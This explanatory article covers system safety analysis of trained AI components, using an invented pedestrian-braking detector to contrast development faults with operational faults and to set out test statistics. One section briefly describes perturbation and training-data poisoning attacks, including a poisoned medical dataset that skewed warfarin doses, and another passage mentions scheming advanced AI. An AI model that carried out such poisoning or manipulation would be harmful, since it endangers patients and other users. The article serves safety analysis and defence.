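# Development faults and operational problems in the safety analysis of AI components

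## What a system safety analysis looks for

Engineers use system safety analysis to work out how a system could reach a state in which people are harmed. They apply it to aircraft, weapons, nuclear plants and cars throughout the system's life. The US Department of Defense's standard *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, covers everything from design and testing to use and disposal.

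Some of these systems now contain an AI component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The rest of the system can be conventional. When an AI component contributes to an accident, the cause may lie in how people specified, trained and tested it, or in something that arose only after it entered use. This distinction affects where investigators look and who can fix the problem, but it is harder to draw for a trained component than for ordinary software.

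### A pedestrian detector

In a human-driven car with automatic emergency braking, a camera films the road ahead, a trained detector marks any pedestrians in the picture, and a controller applies the brakes when the car is about to hit one. In this example, the detector misses 1 in 1,000 pedestrians in dry daylight and 1 in 50 on rainy nights, and rainy nights make up 2% of its makers' test data. All three figures are invented.

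*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar system, a pedestrian braking system called SMIRK. It combines radar with a trained detector and runs in a driving simulator. Its developers released it with its complete safety documentation and warn against ever putting it in a real vehicle.

If the other 98% of the invented test data is dry daylight, the overall miss rate is

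0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.00138,

or about 1 in 725. Someone who saw only that number would think the detector nearly as good everywhere as it is in daylight, although rainy nights, a fiftieth of the data, account for 29% of the misses. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, gives the general form of the sum: mark every input that the model gets wrong, then add up the probabilities of meeting those inputs. So a miss rate always describes a model together with a particular mix of inputs, and a different mix gives a different rate for the same unchanged model.

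Pai points out that a trained model that has stopped learning always gives the same output for the same input, so an image that defeats the detector once will defeat it every time. The randomness in the 1 in 50 comes from which images the detector encounters on the road.

### Training, validation, testing and inference

During training, a program adjusts the detector's internal numbers, called parameters, so that its outputs come closer to the labels that people have attached to example images (here, a box around each pedestrian). Nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like. According to the US National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the training examples take the place of a written specification, and they are always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible combination of inputs.

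In validation, developers run trained versions of the detector on images kept out of training, and use the results to choose a version and adjust its settings. In testing, they measure how well the chosen version performs on images not used in training or validation. In inference, the detector is in operation and produces an answer for each new image.

Safety engineers use "validation" differently from developers. To them, and to the National Academies, verification means checking that the system was built correctly, and validation means checking that it was the right system to build. A developer can validate a detector in an afternoon by comparing scores, but a safety engineer has to show that a car containing the detector does what people need the car to do. Borg and colleagues avoid some of the confusion by calling their three collections of images development data, internal test data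 and verification data, the last of which must not have influenced training in any way.

### Hazards are states of the system

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to one method of hazard analysis, defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. A loss is anything the system's stakeholders cannot accept, such as a death. In the handbook's example of a nuclear power plant, the hazard is the release of radioactive material. Whether the release kills anyone depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest city, which the plant's engineers don't control.

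For the braking car, a suitable hazard would be that the car is heading for a pedestrian, seconds from impact, and is not braking. This may not lead to a collision, since the driver may look up or the pedestrian may jump clear.

"The detector misses a pedestrian" does not belong on the list. Leveson and Thomas count entries like "brake failure" and "operator is distracted" among the common mistakes, because these are possible causes of a hazard, and a missed detection is a cause in just the same way. Most of what anyone can say about development and operation rests on this point. A detector in training on a server is not heading for anybody, however badly it copes with rain. Development does not usually produce hazards. It produces faults, and these contribute to a hazard later, when the detector is in a car and the conditions are wrong. ("Usually", because a company that tries out a half-finished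 car on public roads has already put people in front of it.)

*Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, by Smith, Denney and Pai, describes trained elements as contributing to hazardous states, not as hazards themselves. Component failures are also easy to confuse with their own causes. In *Failure Modes in ML*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Pai (2019) noted that a published list of machine-learning failure modes mixed the ways a component can fail with the ways the steps of developing it can fail. Pai placed the development failures among the potential causes of the component failures.

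*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers of the most advanced AI might argue that their systems are safe, defines "hazard" more broadly, as a "potential source of harm". It calls goal misspecification, where the objective given to a system fails to capture what its developers wanted, a well-established hazard, and then raises the question of whether it is one only when the system is also superintelligent and scheming. Under this definition, a poor training set could be a hazard even before it is used to train a system. The system-state definition can also be applied to advanced AI, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) adopts it.

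Counting development faults as hazards draws attention to problems early, but it narrows the search for remedies. If the hazard is "too few images of rainy nights", the obvious remedy is to collect more images. That is only one of several options when the hazard is defined as a car that is about to hit someone and is not braking. Others include adding a second sensor, lowering the speed in the rain, or handing over to the driver when it gets dark and wet.

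### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the most useful vocabulary for the causes themselves. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error, and it is dormant until it produces one.

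Suppose the developers collected few images of rainy nights, and the finished detector's parameters respond too weakly to a dark coat against a wet road. This fault can stay dormant through a dry summer. It becomes active when a pedestrian in a dark coat steps off the kerb on a wet night and the detector reports an empty road. That report is a failure of the detector and an error within the surrounding braking system, which now represents the road as empty. If the next camera frame corrects the error in time, the braking system does not fail, and Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never show themselves outside the system. If nothing corrects it, the brakes stay off when they should come on. The braking system has then failed, and the car is in the hazardous state.

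This fault existed before anyone accepted the car for use, so it is a development fault. A lens that cracks in the car's second winter would be an operational fault.

Other standards order these terms differently, so a reader who applies the wrong convention to a safety document will mistake the cause for the effect. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, notes that the terms have no consistent meaning across fields, and follows an international software vocabulary in which the error comes first. In that vocabulary, an error can be a human action that produces an incorrect result, and a fault is the resulting flaw in the software.

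The word "failure" is also ambiguous. Leveson and Thomas describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose leg sensors gave false signals as the legs unfolded. Engineers expected the signals but had left them out of the software requirements, so the software treated them as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. Leveson and Thomas consider this an accident in which no component failed. Avižienis and colleagues would still call it a failure, because their definition includes cases where the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. An analyst who looks only for broken parts will miss this kind of problem, including gaps in an AI component's training data, which can exist without any part being broken.

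### The conditions a system is for

Whether 1 miss in 50 counts as a shortcoming depends on what the makers promised. The operational design domain is the set of operating conditions they designed the system for. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, takes the term from a standard for driving automation and includes restrictions on weather, place and time of day in the domain. Khlaaf proposes extending the term to AI systems in general, arguing that a general-purpose model without a stated range of use has so many applications that assessing its risk becomes intractable. Pai uses the term more narrowly, for the description of the inputs a model has to handle.

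If the braking system's domain includes rainy nights, the detector performs inadequately within the range its makers claimed. They could instead exclude rainy nights, but the vehicle would then have to recognise them and respond safely. According to the University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, developers of autonomous vehicles should show that the vehicle is safe within the stated conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for instance by handing control to a driver. Detection is difficult because, as the National Academies observe, a mechanism that relies on trained vision to recognise bad weather will make errors of its own.

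### The steps of an analysis

The Department of Defense divides the process into eight elements, and the National Academies divide it into eight steps. The lists differ, but at their core both involve identifying the hazards, rating the risk of each, finding the causes, setting safety requirements, and checking that the system meets them.

The analyst first decides which losses matter and what the system includes, then lists the hazards. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten. Emergency braking has at least two, because the car can fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it can brake hard when the road ahead is clear and be hit from behind. Borg and colleagues call these "missed pedestrian" and "ghost braking". Under the stricter test, which requires a hazard to be a state of the system, "missed pedestrian" describes a failure of the braking function more than a state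 of the car, an example of how easily practitioners confuse the two.

Risk combines how bad the resulting accident would be with how likely it is. The Department of Defense sorts severity into four categories and probability into six levels, and uses a grid to assign a risk level to each combination. A hazard that could kill someone falls in the top severity category, "catastrophic". Its risk is "serious" if the accident is unlikely but possible during the life of one vehicle, and still "medium" if the accident is so unlikely that engineers can assume it will not happen. Only eliminating the hazard lowers the risk further, and warnings and training never count as elimination.

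Borg and colleagues also consider whether the driver can prevent an accident. They rate a missed pedestrian as more severe than ghost braking but far easier to control, because the driver can still brake for a pedestrian but can do nothing about a car that brakes by itself. The detector's 1 in 50 cannot be used directly as the probability of an accident, because an accident also requires a pedestrian in the car's path on a rainy night and a driver who fails to react.

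An analyst can search for causes in two directions. In a top-down analysis, such as fault tree analysis, the analyst starts from the hazard, asks what could bring the car into that state, and then asks what could cause each of those things, continuing down to individual parts. In a bottom-up analysis, such as failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst starts from one component, lists the ways it could fail, and traces each failure to its effect on the car.

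Requirements then carry the result back to the people who build the parts. Leveson and Thomas get the first one by turning the hazard around, so that here the car must brake whenever it is about to hit a pedestrian. SMIRK's top requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, and Borg and colleagues split it in two for the trained component. It must identify pedestrians once the radar puts a collision less than four seconds away, and it must reject false detections that do not resemble its training data. Numbers come next. Within 50 metres the component may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians, which sounds alarming until one notices that the camera delivers ten frames a second. A further requirement says that in 99% of runs of five consecutive frames, the component may miss a pedestrian in at most one frame. (The invented 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50 count whole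 pedestrians, not frames.)

Borg and colleagues took most of their thresholds from earlier work. Pai tries to derive one from the hazard, for an aircraft with a trained detector that looks for No Entry signs on the ground. Aviation guidance allows a minor hazard like this once in 1,000 flight hours. A fault tree assigns missed signs a share of that, 4 in 10,000 flights, and Pai halves the share, assuming that an aircraft meets two signs in an average four-hour flight. The limit for the trained component is therefore 2 in 10,000 flights. Someone can trace that number back to the hazard and dispute it, which is hard to do with a round accuracy target.

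If the invented detector were allowed no more than 1 miss in 500, it would pass over the whole test set, where it misses 1 in 725, but on rainy nights it would miss at ten times the allowed rate. Verifying performance separately in each scenario, as the National Academies want developers to do, would expose this failure. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that good scores for a model are necessary but do not establish safety, which depends on how the parts and the people interact. Even if the detector passed in every scenario, someone would still have to test whether the car stops when the detector is working with its radar, brakes and driver.

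## Development faults and operational faults

The shortage of rainy-night images and the cracked lens entered the braking system at different times. Avižienis and colleagues divide a system's life into two phases, development and use, at the moment someone decides that it has passed its acceptance tests and is ready for service. A fault belongs to the phase in which it arises, however long it then takes to do any damage. (Changes made after acceptance count as development again.)

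Faults can come from the system's environment in each phase. The development environment consists of the physical world, the developers, their tools, and the production and test facilities. For instance, a bug in the labelling software could shift the boxes around pedestrians in thousands of training images, even if no developer made a labelling mistake. The operational environment consists of the physical world, the people who maintain the system, its users, other systems that supply it with services, infrastructure such as electricity and satellite positioning, and intruders.

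### Eight viewpoints

Phase is one of eight viewpoints from which Avižienis and colleagues classify a fault, and each viewpoint has two possible values. *Dependability and its Threats*, a set of conference slides by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell on the same taxonomy, lists them all. Here they are applied to the two faults in the braking car, assuming age and cold cracked the lens.

| Viewpoint | Possible values | Too few rainy-night images | Cracked lens |
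|---|---|---|---|
| Phase of creation or occurrence | Development or operational | Development | Operational |
| System boundary | Internal or external | Internal | Internal |
| Phenomenological cause | Natural or human-made | Human-made | Natural |
| Dimension | Hardware or software | Software | Hardware |
| Objective | Malicious or non-malicious | Non-malicious | Does not apply |
| Intent | Deliberate or non-deliberate | Depends on what the team knew | Does not apply |
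| Capability | Accidental or incompetence | Needs a professional judgement | Does not apply |
| Persistence | Permanent or transient | Permanent | Permanent |

The missing images count as software only because the taxonomy has no separate value for data.

A fault can be deliberate without being malicious, for example if the team knew it had few rainy-night images and released the detector anyway to meet a deadline. Avižienis and colleagues say that such faults generally come from trade-offs, and that people often recognise them as faults only after the system has behaved unacceptably. They also distinguish accidents from incompetence, which can extend to a whole organisation. They expect a board of inquiry or a court to decide between the two when people have been hurt.

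Eight viewpoints with two values each give 256 combinations, but most of these make no sense, since nature has no objectives and cannot be incompetent. Avižienis and colleagues identify 31 likely combinations and allow that others may turn up. They sort the 31 into three groups:

- Development faults are all those that arise during development.
- Physical faults are all those that affect hardware.
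- Interaction faults are all those that come from outside the system while it is in use.

The groups overlap. A manufacturing defect in the camera's chip is both a development fault and a physical fault, and a cosmic ray that disturbs the chip on the road is both a physical fault and an interaction fault. No development fault is also an interaction fault, because interaction faults occur only in use.

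Among the 31 combinations, the only internal faults that arise in use are forms of physical deterioration. Software does not deteriorate physically, so any fault in conventional software after acceptance must either have been there already or have come from outside.

### Vulnerabilities

An external fault usually harms a system only if the system already has a vulnerability, which Avižienis and colleagues define as an internal fault that enables an external fault to do harm. They first say that a vulnerability is necessary, and later that interaction faults "usually" need one.

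Avižienis and colleagues take their main example from computer security. A programmer forgets to make the software check the length of the data it receives, and years later an intruder sends data that is too long and takes control of the machine. The failure needed both the missing check, which is an internal, non-malicious development fault, and the intrusion, which is an external, malicious operational fault. They see an obvious similarity with radiation or electrical interference that gets into a device because its designers left out the shielding.

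Many failures have one cause from development and one from operation, but some vulnerabilities are themselves operational faults. For example, a mechanic might leave a diagnostic port unlocked, and a thief might use it a month later.

Some failures involve only a development fault. When a detector misses a pedestrian in a dark coat who steps off the kerb on a wet night, the pedestrian activates a gap in the detector's training but is an ordinary input that the system is meant to handle. If the dark coat counted as an operational fault, every missed pedestrian would involve both a development fault and an operational fault, and the distinction would be useless.

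### Systematic and random hardware failures

Functional safety engineers, who work on control systems that protect people from machinery and industrial plant, divide failures according to whether the hardware wore out. Ladkin's *Systematic and random error in systems* (2018), a post to the System Safety mailing list, quotes the definitions in IEC 61508, the field's main international standard. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause that people can remove only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar. The standard classifies every failure of a safety-related system as one or the other.

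A manufacturer that has tested thousands of cameras can predict fairly accurately how many will fail in a year, though not which ones or when. The standard holds that nobody can accurately predict the rate of systematic failures, because the events that lead to them are too hard to predict. Replacing a worn camera with an identical new one solves the problem, but reinstalling a faulty program does not remove the fault.

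Conventional software has only systematic failures, because a program cannot wear out. If a program fails, it will fail the same way again whenever it receives the same inputs in the same state. Its failures can look random because the conditions that cause them seldom occur together. The International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia lists some of these conditions: a particular combination of inputs, something in the environment, bad sensor data, or an operator's data-entry mistake.

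Even software ageing, the gradual decline of a running program, starts with a development fault, according to Avižienis and colleagues. For example, a program may fail to release memory it no longer needs and slow down until it crashes. Restarting the program clears the memory, but the leak then begins again.

A trained detector that has stopped learning also fails systematically, so its 1 miss in 50 on rainy nights is not a failure rate of the kind that a worn camera has. (Car makers have a further term, functional insufficiency, for a shortcoming that can cause a hazard although nothing has broken.)

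*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, has a section on avoiding "systematic errors due to data", since a trained algorithm inherits the imperfections of its data. It also warns that AI development methods are very different from those that conventional safety standards recommend. This difference is a serious problem because engineers who cannot measure the rate of systematic failures must rely on evidence that the developers followed good methods. In 2024 there was no general agreement on what good safety practice for AI was.

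Systematic failures can result from operational faults as well as development faults, so the division between systematic and random failures does not match the division between development and operational faults. The standard includes mistakes in installing and operating hardware among the causes of systematic failure. For example, if a mechanic enters the wrong setting on a car already in service, the fault is operational and the resulting failure is systematic.

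Morgan (2018), in a reply also titled *Systematic and random error in systems*, found the definition of random hardware failure incomplete. Morgan's example was stray photons that flip a bit in a computer's memory. The hardware has not degraded, so on a literal reading of the definition the bit flip is a systematic failure, although it happens at random. It fits more easily into the 2004 taxonomy, as a natural, external fault that occurs in use.

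### Thirty-four incidents in conventional control systems

*Out of control* (2003) is a booklet from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's workplace safety regulator. Its analysis of incidents has not changed since the first edition in 1995, so it provides a baseline from conventional control systems. IPESearch's trade article *Avoiding errors when designing safety systems* (2024) calls it one of the most cited publications on functional safety.

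FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004) summarises the findings. The booklet describes 12 incidents in detail, including fatal crushing, an amputation, gas releases and a drilling rig that began to list, and summarises another 22. HSE assigned each of the 34 a primary cause:

| Activity in which the primary cause arose | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Specification | 44% |
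| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

FMLink concludes that about three-fifths of control system failures are built in before operation begins. This figure combines specification with design and implementation, which together account for 59%. Including installation and commissioning, which also come before normal operation, raises the total to 65%. Counting later changes to the system as development, as Avižienis and colleagues do, raises it to 85%. Anyone who relies on the three-fifths figure should therefore state which phases it includes.

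The sample is also small, so each incident is about three percentage points. HSE wanted to raise awareness by presenting cases with obvious, preventable defects, not to estimate a national rate. The study is good evidence that causes arising before operation can account for most of a set of serious accidents, but weaker evidence for any exact proportion.

The conference slides give rough proportions for larger populations of failures. In computer systems such as back-end servers, development faults account for about 60% of failures, human-made interaction faults for about 20%, and physical faults for the rest. In larger controlled systems, such as airliners and the telephone network, development faults account for only 15–20% and human-made interaction faults for 40–50%. But Avizienis and colleagues note that analysts who look for the root of interaction faults can often trace them to development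 faults. For example, an operator may press the wrong button because the designers put two similar buttons side by side. The share attributed to development faults in these systems may therefore be low partly because some investigations stopped at the operator's mistake.

These numbers cannot show what the proportions would be for AI components. However, HSE's largest category was inadequate specification, and for a trained component, the training examples convey much of what a specification otherwise would.

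### Origin, activation, discovery and blame

Suppose the detector's developers finish collecting images in March, with few from rainy nights. The car goes on sale the following January. In November, the detector misses a pedestrian on a wet road. An engineer finds the gap in the data in February, and two years later a court orders the carmaker to pay damages. The gap was a development fault from the start, even before anyone knew about it, because the classification depends only on when the fault was introduced.

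A fault can also be discovered before it is activated. Avižienis and colleagues say that preventive maintenance includes removing development faults that have already caused errors in similar systems. If the carmaker updates every car after the November accident, it removes the fault from cars that have never been driven on a rainy night. Microprocessor makers keep finding development faults for as long as a chip is in use, and publish them in lists called errata.

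A failure may not reveal whether its cause arose during development or operation. Some development faults become active only under complicated conditions that engineers struggle to reproduce. These faults look so much like brief physical disturbances that Avižienis and colleagues group the two as "intermittent faults". An engineer who knows only that the car failed to brake once, and has no recording, can't tell whether the detector has a blind spot or the camera briefly malfunctioned.

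The taxonomy records when a fault arose, not who is to blame for it. A carmaker that buys a detector from a supplier, for example, can acquire a development fault that none of its own staff made. Who should have prevented or found the fault is a matter for contracts and courts.

The five invented cases below test the distinction. In the second case, the detector gives each possible pedestrian a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the car ignores any that score below a set threshold.

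| Case | What activates the fault | Phase of the fault | Failure under IEC 61508 | Related development fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mislabelled images:** labellers mark people under umbrellas as street furniture | Someone with an umbrella crosses the road | Development | Systematic | The wrong labels themselves |
| **Wrong threshold:** an installer enters 0.9 instead of 0.6 | A pedestrian scores 0.8 | Development before acceptance, operational after it | Systematic | The software accepts 0.9 without a warning |
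| **Ageing camera:** the lens clouds over | A pedestrian appears in poor light | Operational | Random hardware | The car has no check on image quality |
| **Tampered input:** someone puts up a pattern that hides pedestrians from the detector | The pattern comes into view beside a pedestrian | Operational | Systematic, since no hardware has degraded | The detector is sensitive to the pattern |
| **Use outside the intended conditions:** a driver relies on the system in snow, which its makers excluded | A pedestrian appears in the snow | Operational, unless the exclusion was unreasonable | Systematic | The car does not recognise snow and alert the driver |

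Only the mislabelled images are easy to classify. Classifying the wrong threshold depends on when the car is accepted, which for a mass-produced car could be when the model is approved or when each car is handed over. If an installer sets the wrong threshold between those two dates, it is an operational fault if approval counts as acceptance and a development fault if handover does. Once the car is in service, Avižienis and colleagues would call the wrong setting a configuration fault, which is a kind of operational fault.

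Whether the ageing camera's clouded lens is an internal or external fault depends on where the analyst draws the system boundary. It is internal for an analyst studying the whole car but external for one studying only the detector, because a component's failure is an external fault for whatever relies on that component. The fault is operational in both analyses, but they lead to different repairs. The first analyst replaces the lens, while the second may ask why the detector fails on slightly cloudy images.

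Snow is the hardest case. If the makers clearly excluded it and the driver knew, the misuse is an operational fault. If they sold the car in a country with four months of snow a year, the driver's behaviour is the same, but the exclusion looks like a failure to specify what the system was for, which Avižienis and colleagues treat as a fault in the specification.

### Component failures and process failures in one list

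*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a joint project of Microsoft and Harvard, lists 17 ways in which machine learning can fail. It divides them into 11 intentional failures, for which an attacker is responsible, and 6 unintentional ones. This division matches the "objective" viewpoint in the 2004 taxonomy, but the paper does not also sort the failures by phase.

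In a perturbation attack, the attacker alters an input to a finished model, for instance by adding noise to an X-ray image so that the model classifies a normal scan as abnormal. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which poisoning 8% of a medical dataset changed a model's dose of the blood thinner warfarin by about 75% for half of the patients. A hospital could defend against the perturbation attack by checking the images it receives, but checking incoming patients' records would not prevent the poisoning attack, because the model would already contain the fault when the hospital received it.

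The unintentional failures mix phases in another way. "Common corruption" means that a system cannot handle ordinary disturbances such as tilted, zoomed or noisy images. "Incomplete testing" means that nobody tested the system in the realistic conditions it is meant for. A detector can exhibit common corruption on the road, but incomplete testing is an omission by its developers and does not by itself make the detector miss anybody. If the detector handles noisy images badly, it had that fault before the testers skipped those images.

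In December 2019, a member of the System Safety mailing list posted a link to the web version of Microsoft's *Failure modes in machine learning*. Pai, another member, then asked whether it was common to combine failures of components with failures of the process that produces them, as this list does.

Combining development faults and operational problems causes trouble for an engineer filling in an FMEA table. One missed pedestrian could appear twice, as "common corruption" and as "incomplete testing", and look like two separate risks. The engineer would do better to enter the missed pedestrian as the component's failure, the detector's weakness with noisy images as the fault that caused it, and the incomplete testing as the reason nobody caught that fault in time.

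The mixture is less of a problem when the list is used as intended. Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted to give developers, security staff, lawyers and policymakers a shared vocabulary, and they report that Microsoft changed its development process as a result, so that its engineers now check machine-learning systems for threats before deployment. A reminder to test properly belongs on such a checklist. Microsoft has since published a separate taxonomy for AI agents, announced in *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025).

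### Who decides what the fault was

Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so identifying one requires judgment. Suppose a detector missed a pedestrian because its parameters responded too weakly to a dark coat. This happened because it was trained on few rainy-night images, as the recording drives had ended in March when the money ran out. An engineer might identify the lack of images as the fault, and a manager might identify the budget. The carmaker's lawyer might point to the driver, who was looking at a phone. The conference slides call this part of the definition a "facility for stopping recursion" because every cause has causes of its own, and calling one of them the fault ends the search. A critic could fairly say that "development fault" then reflects where the analyst stopped more than it describes the accident.

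The criticism applies to any claim about the single fault behind an accident, including HSE's "primary causes". It has less force against classifying each fault separately. Once the analysts agree on the system boundary and the moment of acceptance, they can use the image archive to establish what the developers had collected by March, and the phone records to establish what the driver was doing in November. The engineer and the lawyer can agree on both dates while disagreeing about which fault mattered more. Avižienis and colleagues say that system failures often result from several coexisting faults, so an accident report can list every fault and classify each one separately.

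Engineers can also test a proposed cause. According to IEC 61508, they can induce a systematic failure by simulating its cause. If someone blames the threshold of 0.9, an engineer can replay the recorded images at 0.9 and then at 0.6. If the car does not brake at either setting, the threshold alone does not explain the accident.

Much of the classification's use comes before any accident. Avižienis and colleagues intend the classes to help people decide which faults a system's specification should cover. The braking system's designers can plan for clouded lenses, wrong settings and gaps in the training data without knowing which of them will contribute to a collision or whom a court would hold responsible.

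## How the life cycle of a learned component differs from conventional software

The braking car contains both learned and conventional software. Developers trained its detector on labelled images, and a programmer wrote the controller that decides when to brake. Suppose the controller brakes if the car would reach a detected pedestrian within 1.5 seconds. At 10 metres per second (36 km/h), it brakes when the pedestrian is 15 metres away.

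Safety engineers often draw the development of conventional software as a V. The left side runs down from requirements to design, coding is at the bottom, and the right side runs up through verification and validation. The National Academies keep this shape for learned components but change the work in every phase.

### Specification

*Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022), a report for the US Navy, describes two ways to specify a conventional program. Engineers can state which output belongs to each input, or state the rules the program must follow. A rule for a vehicle controller, for example, can give an answer for every distance and speed, including combinations that nobody has driven.

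Developers of a learned component choose a dataset and a training objective, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. The specification is whatever those two choices imply. Kroll and Berzins ask what a system without an explicit specification can be verified against. The pedestrian detector's dataset gives the right answers only for the images it contains. The National Academies explain that, for other images, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between training examples should get an answer between their labels. This is plausible for a pedestrian at 20 metres when the data include pedestrians at 15 and 25, but it helps less with someone in a carnival costume, who may not resemble any of the training examples.

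Safety engineers write requirements that limit how often a learned component may be wrong, but don't specify how it should recognise a pedestrian, for example. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) considers "Detect a pedestrian in the road" too vague. The requirement must also specify who counts as a pedestrian, at what distance, how much of the person may be hidden, and how many consecutive misses the car can tolerate.

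*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through an example with stop signs. (ISO/PAS 8800 is the international specification for AI in road vehicles.) Vehicle-level analysts first decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. They then use this limit, the camera's frame rate and the car's braking distance to set a requirement for the component, which must detect stop signs correctly in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.

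A detector could meet that requirement by missing one frame in twenty of every sign, which would rarely matter, or by missing one sign in twenty completely. The second case is realistic because successive frames of the same sign look much alike and a fixed model tends to treat them alike. Burton's list of possible requirements includes a maximum number of successive errors, which would rule out missing a sign completely. SMIRK's rule about runs of five frames has the same effect.

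### Design and implementation

An auditor can trace the controller's 1.5-second threshold from the requirement to the design, the line of code and the tests that exercise it. If the programmer had divided by the speed in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second, the car would brake at 54 metres instead of 15. A developer could find the line, correct it and rerun the tests.

The detector has code too, but that code does the same multiplications and additions whatever the detector has learned. The learned behaviour is spread over the detector's parameters, which may number in the millions, and nobody can identify the ones that implement "recognise people under umbrellas". A reviewer could find every line of code correct and still not know whether the detector recognises people under umbrellas.

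Most of the design decisions concern data. The National Academies suggest that designers train trial versions on increasing amounts of data and plot the accuracy as a learning curve, which they can use to estimate how much data a given accuracy will take. Suppose that halving the detector's miss rate takes four times as many images. Going from 1 miss in 50 on rainy nights to 1 in 500 would then take about 100 times as many rainy-night images, and a second sensor might be cheaper. Designers therefore set the accuracy target by weighing the cost of greater accuracy against the cost of coping with errors elsewhere in the car.

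More data will not remove every error. Some uncertainty comes from having too few examples, but some comes from noisy measurements, inconsistent labels or things the camera cannot see, such as a child behind a parked van. Once the learning curve has flattened, a better camera may reduce errors more than another year of recording.

Correcting a single mistake is also harder. Kroll and Berzins say that developers can't fix the failures of many learned systems one at a time, the way they might in conventional software. If a detector misses a pedestrian, the developers would normally retrain it, which changes parameters that also affect its output on other images.

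### Verification and release

Testers can try the controller with pedestrians at 14, 15 and 16 metres. Its code treats every distance under 15 metres alike, so they can be fairly sure about 9 metres without trying it. They cannot generalise from a few tests of the detector in the same way. Mathematical methods can prove that some networks withstand certain narrow changes to an image, such as small alterations to its pixels, but the National Academies report that these methods do not scale to large networks, so verification has to rely on testing.

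A learned component can also pass its tests for the wrong reason. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. If the test images had come from the same collection as the training images, they would have had the same snowy backgrounds, and the system would have scored well. The National Academies recommend altering the backgrounds to see whether the answers change. They also want a separate team to set its own data requirements and collect its own verification data.

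Burton writes the ideal requirement as a formula. For every input i that satisfies the assumptions A about the conditions of use, the output of the system M should satisfy the guarantee G:

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)) for every i.

Nobody can prove this for a realistic detector, so Burton replaces it with a weaker condition on probabilities:

P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ AC.

AC is the acceptance criterion, which would be 0.998 for a limit of 1 miss in 500. Burton says that nobody can perfectly describe how often each input occurs in something as complex as road traffic, so any measured failure rate only approximates the rate on the road.

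The controller's makers would aim to pass every test before release, whereas the detector's makers expect to release it with errors, some of which they know about. According to Hawkins's summary, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to tell the designers of the surrounding system when the AI system does not fully meet its requirements or meets them only for some inputs. The car's designers can then limit where it operates or add another safeguard.

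The release decision rests partly on assumptions that nobody can check in advance. For example, a developer may add a monitor to the detector that raises an alarm at unfamiliar objects, and test the monitor on unfamiliar objects the team has thought of. According to the National Academies, nobody can establish before deployment whether those objects represent the ones the car will encounter.

### How many tests are enough

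Suppose a component fails with an unknown probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want to rule out any value of p that would make such a clean record unlikely, and the usual cut-off for "unlikely" is 5%. Setting the chance equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, they need

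3 / 0.0001 = 30,000 trials.

A component that fails on average once in 10,000 trials still has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. If a component fails once during testing, showing with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 trials.

Showing that the braking detector misses no more than 1 in 500 pedestrians on rainy nights requires testing it on 1,500 rainy-night pedestrians without a miss. Rainy nights make up 2% of the makers' test data, so they would need to collect 75,000 pedestrians at that share, unless they specifically sought out rainy nights.

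The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. The camera in SMIRK delivers ten frames a second, so 30,000 frames is only 50 minutes of film. If each pedestrian is in view for three seconds, those frames show 1,000 people, and 1,000 trials support a claim of about 1 in 333. Even that claim is too strong if all 1,000 people were crossing the same street on the same evening. Rerunning the same images adds no evidence, because an unchanged detector will produce the same outputs.

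It also assumes that the trials come from the conditions of use, in the right proportions. The detector misses 1 pedestrian in 725 when rainy nights make up a fiftieth of the data. If the car's buyers meet a fifth of their pedestrians on rainy nights, the miss rate becomes

0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.0048,

or about 1 in 208. Staged or simulated trials can break the assumption as well. So can test images that the developers have already used to choose between versions, since the winning version is partly the one that happened to suit those images.

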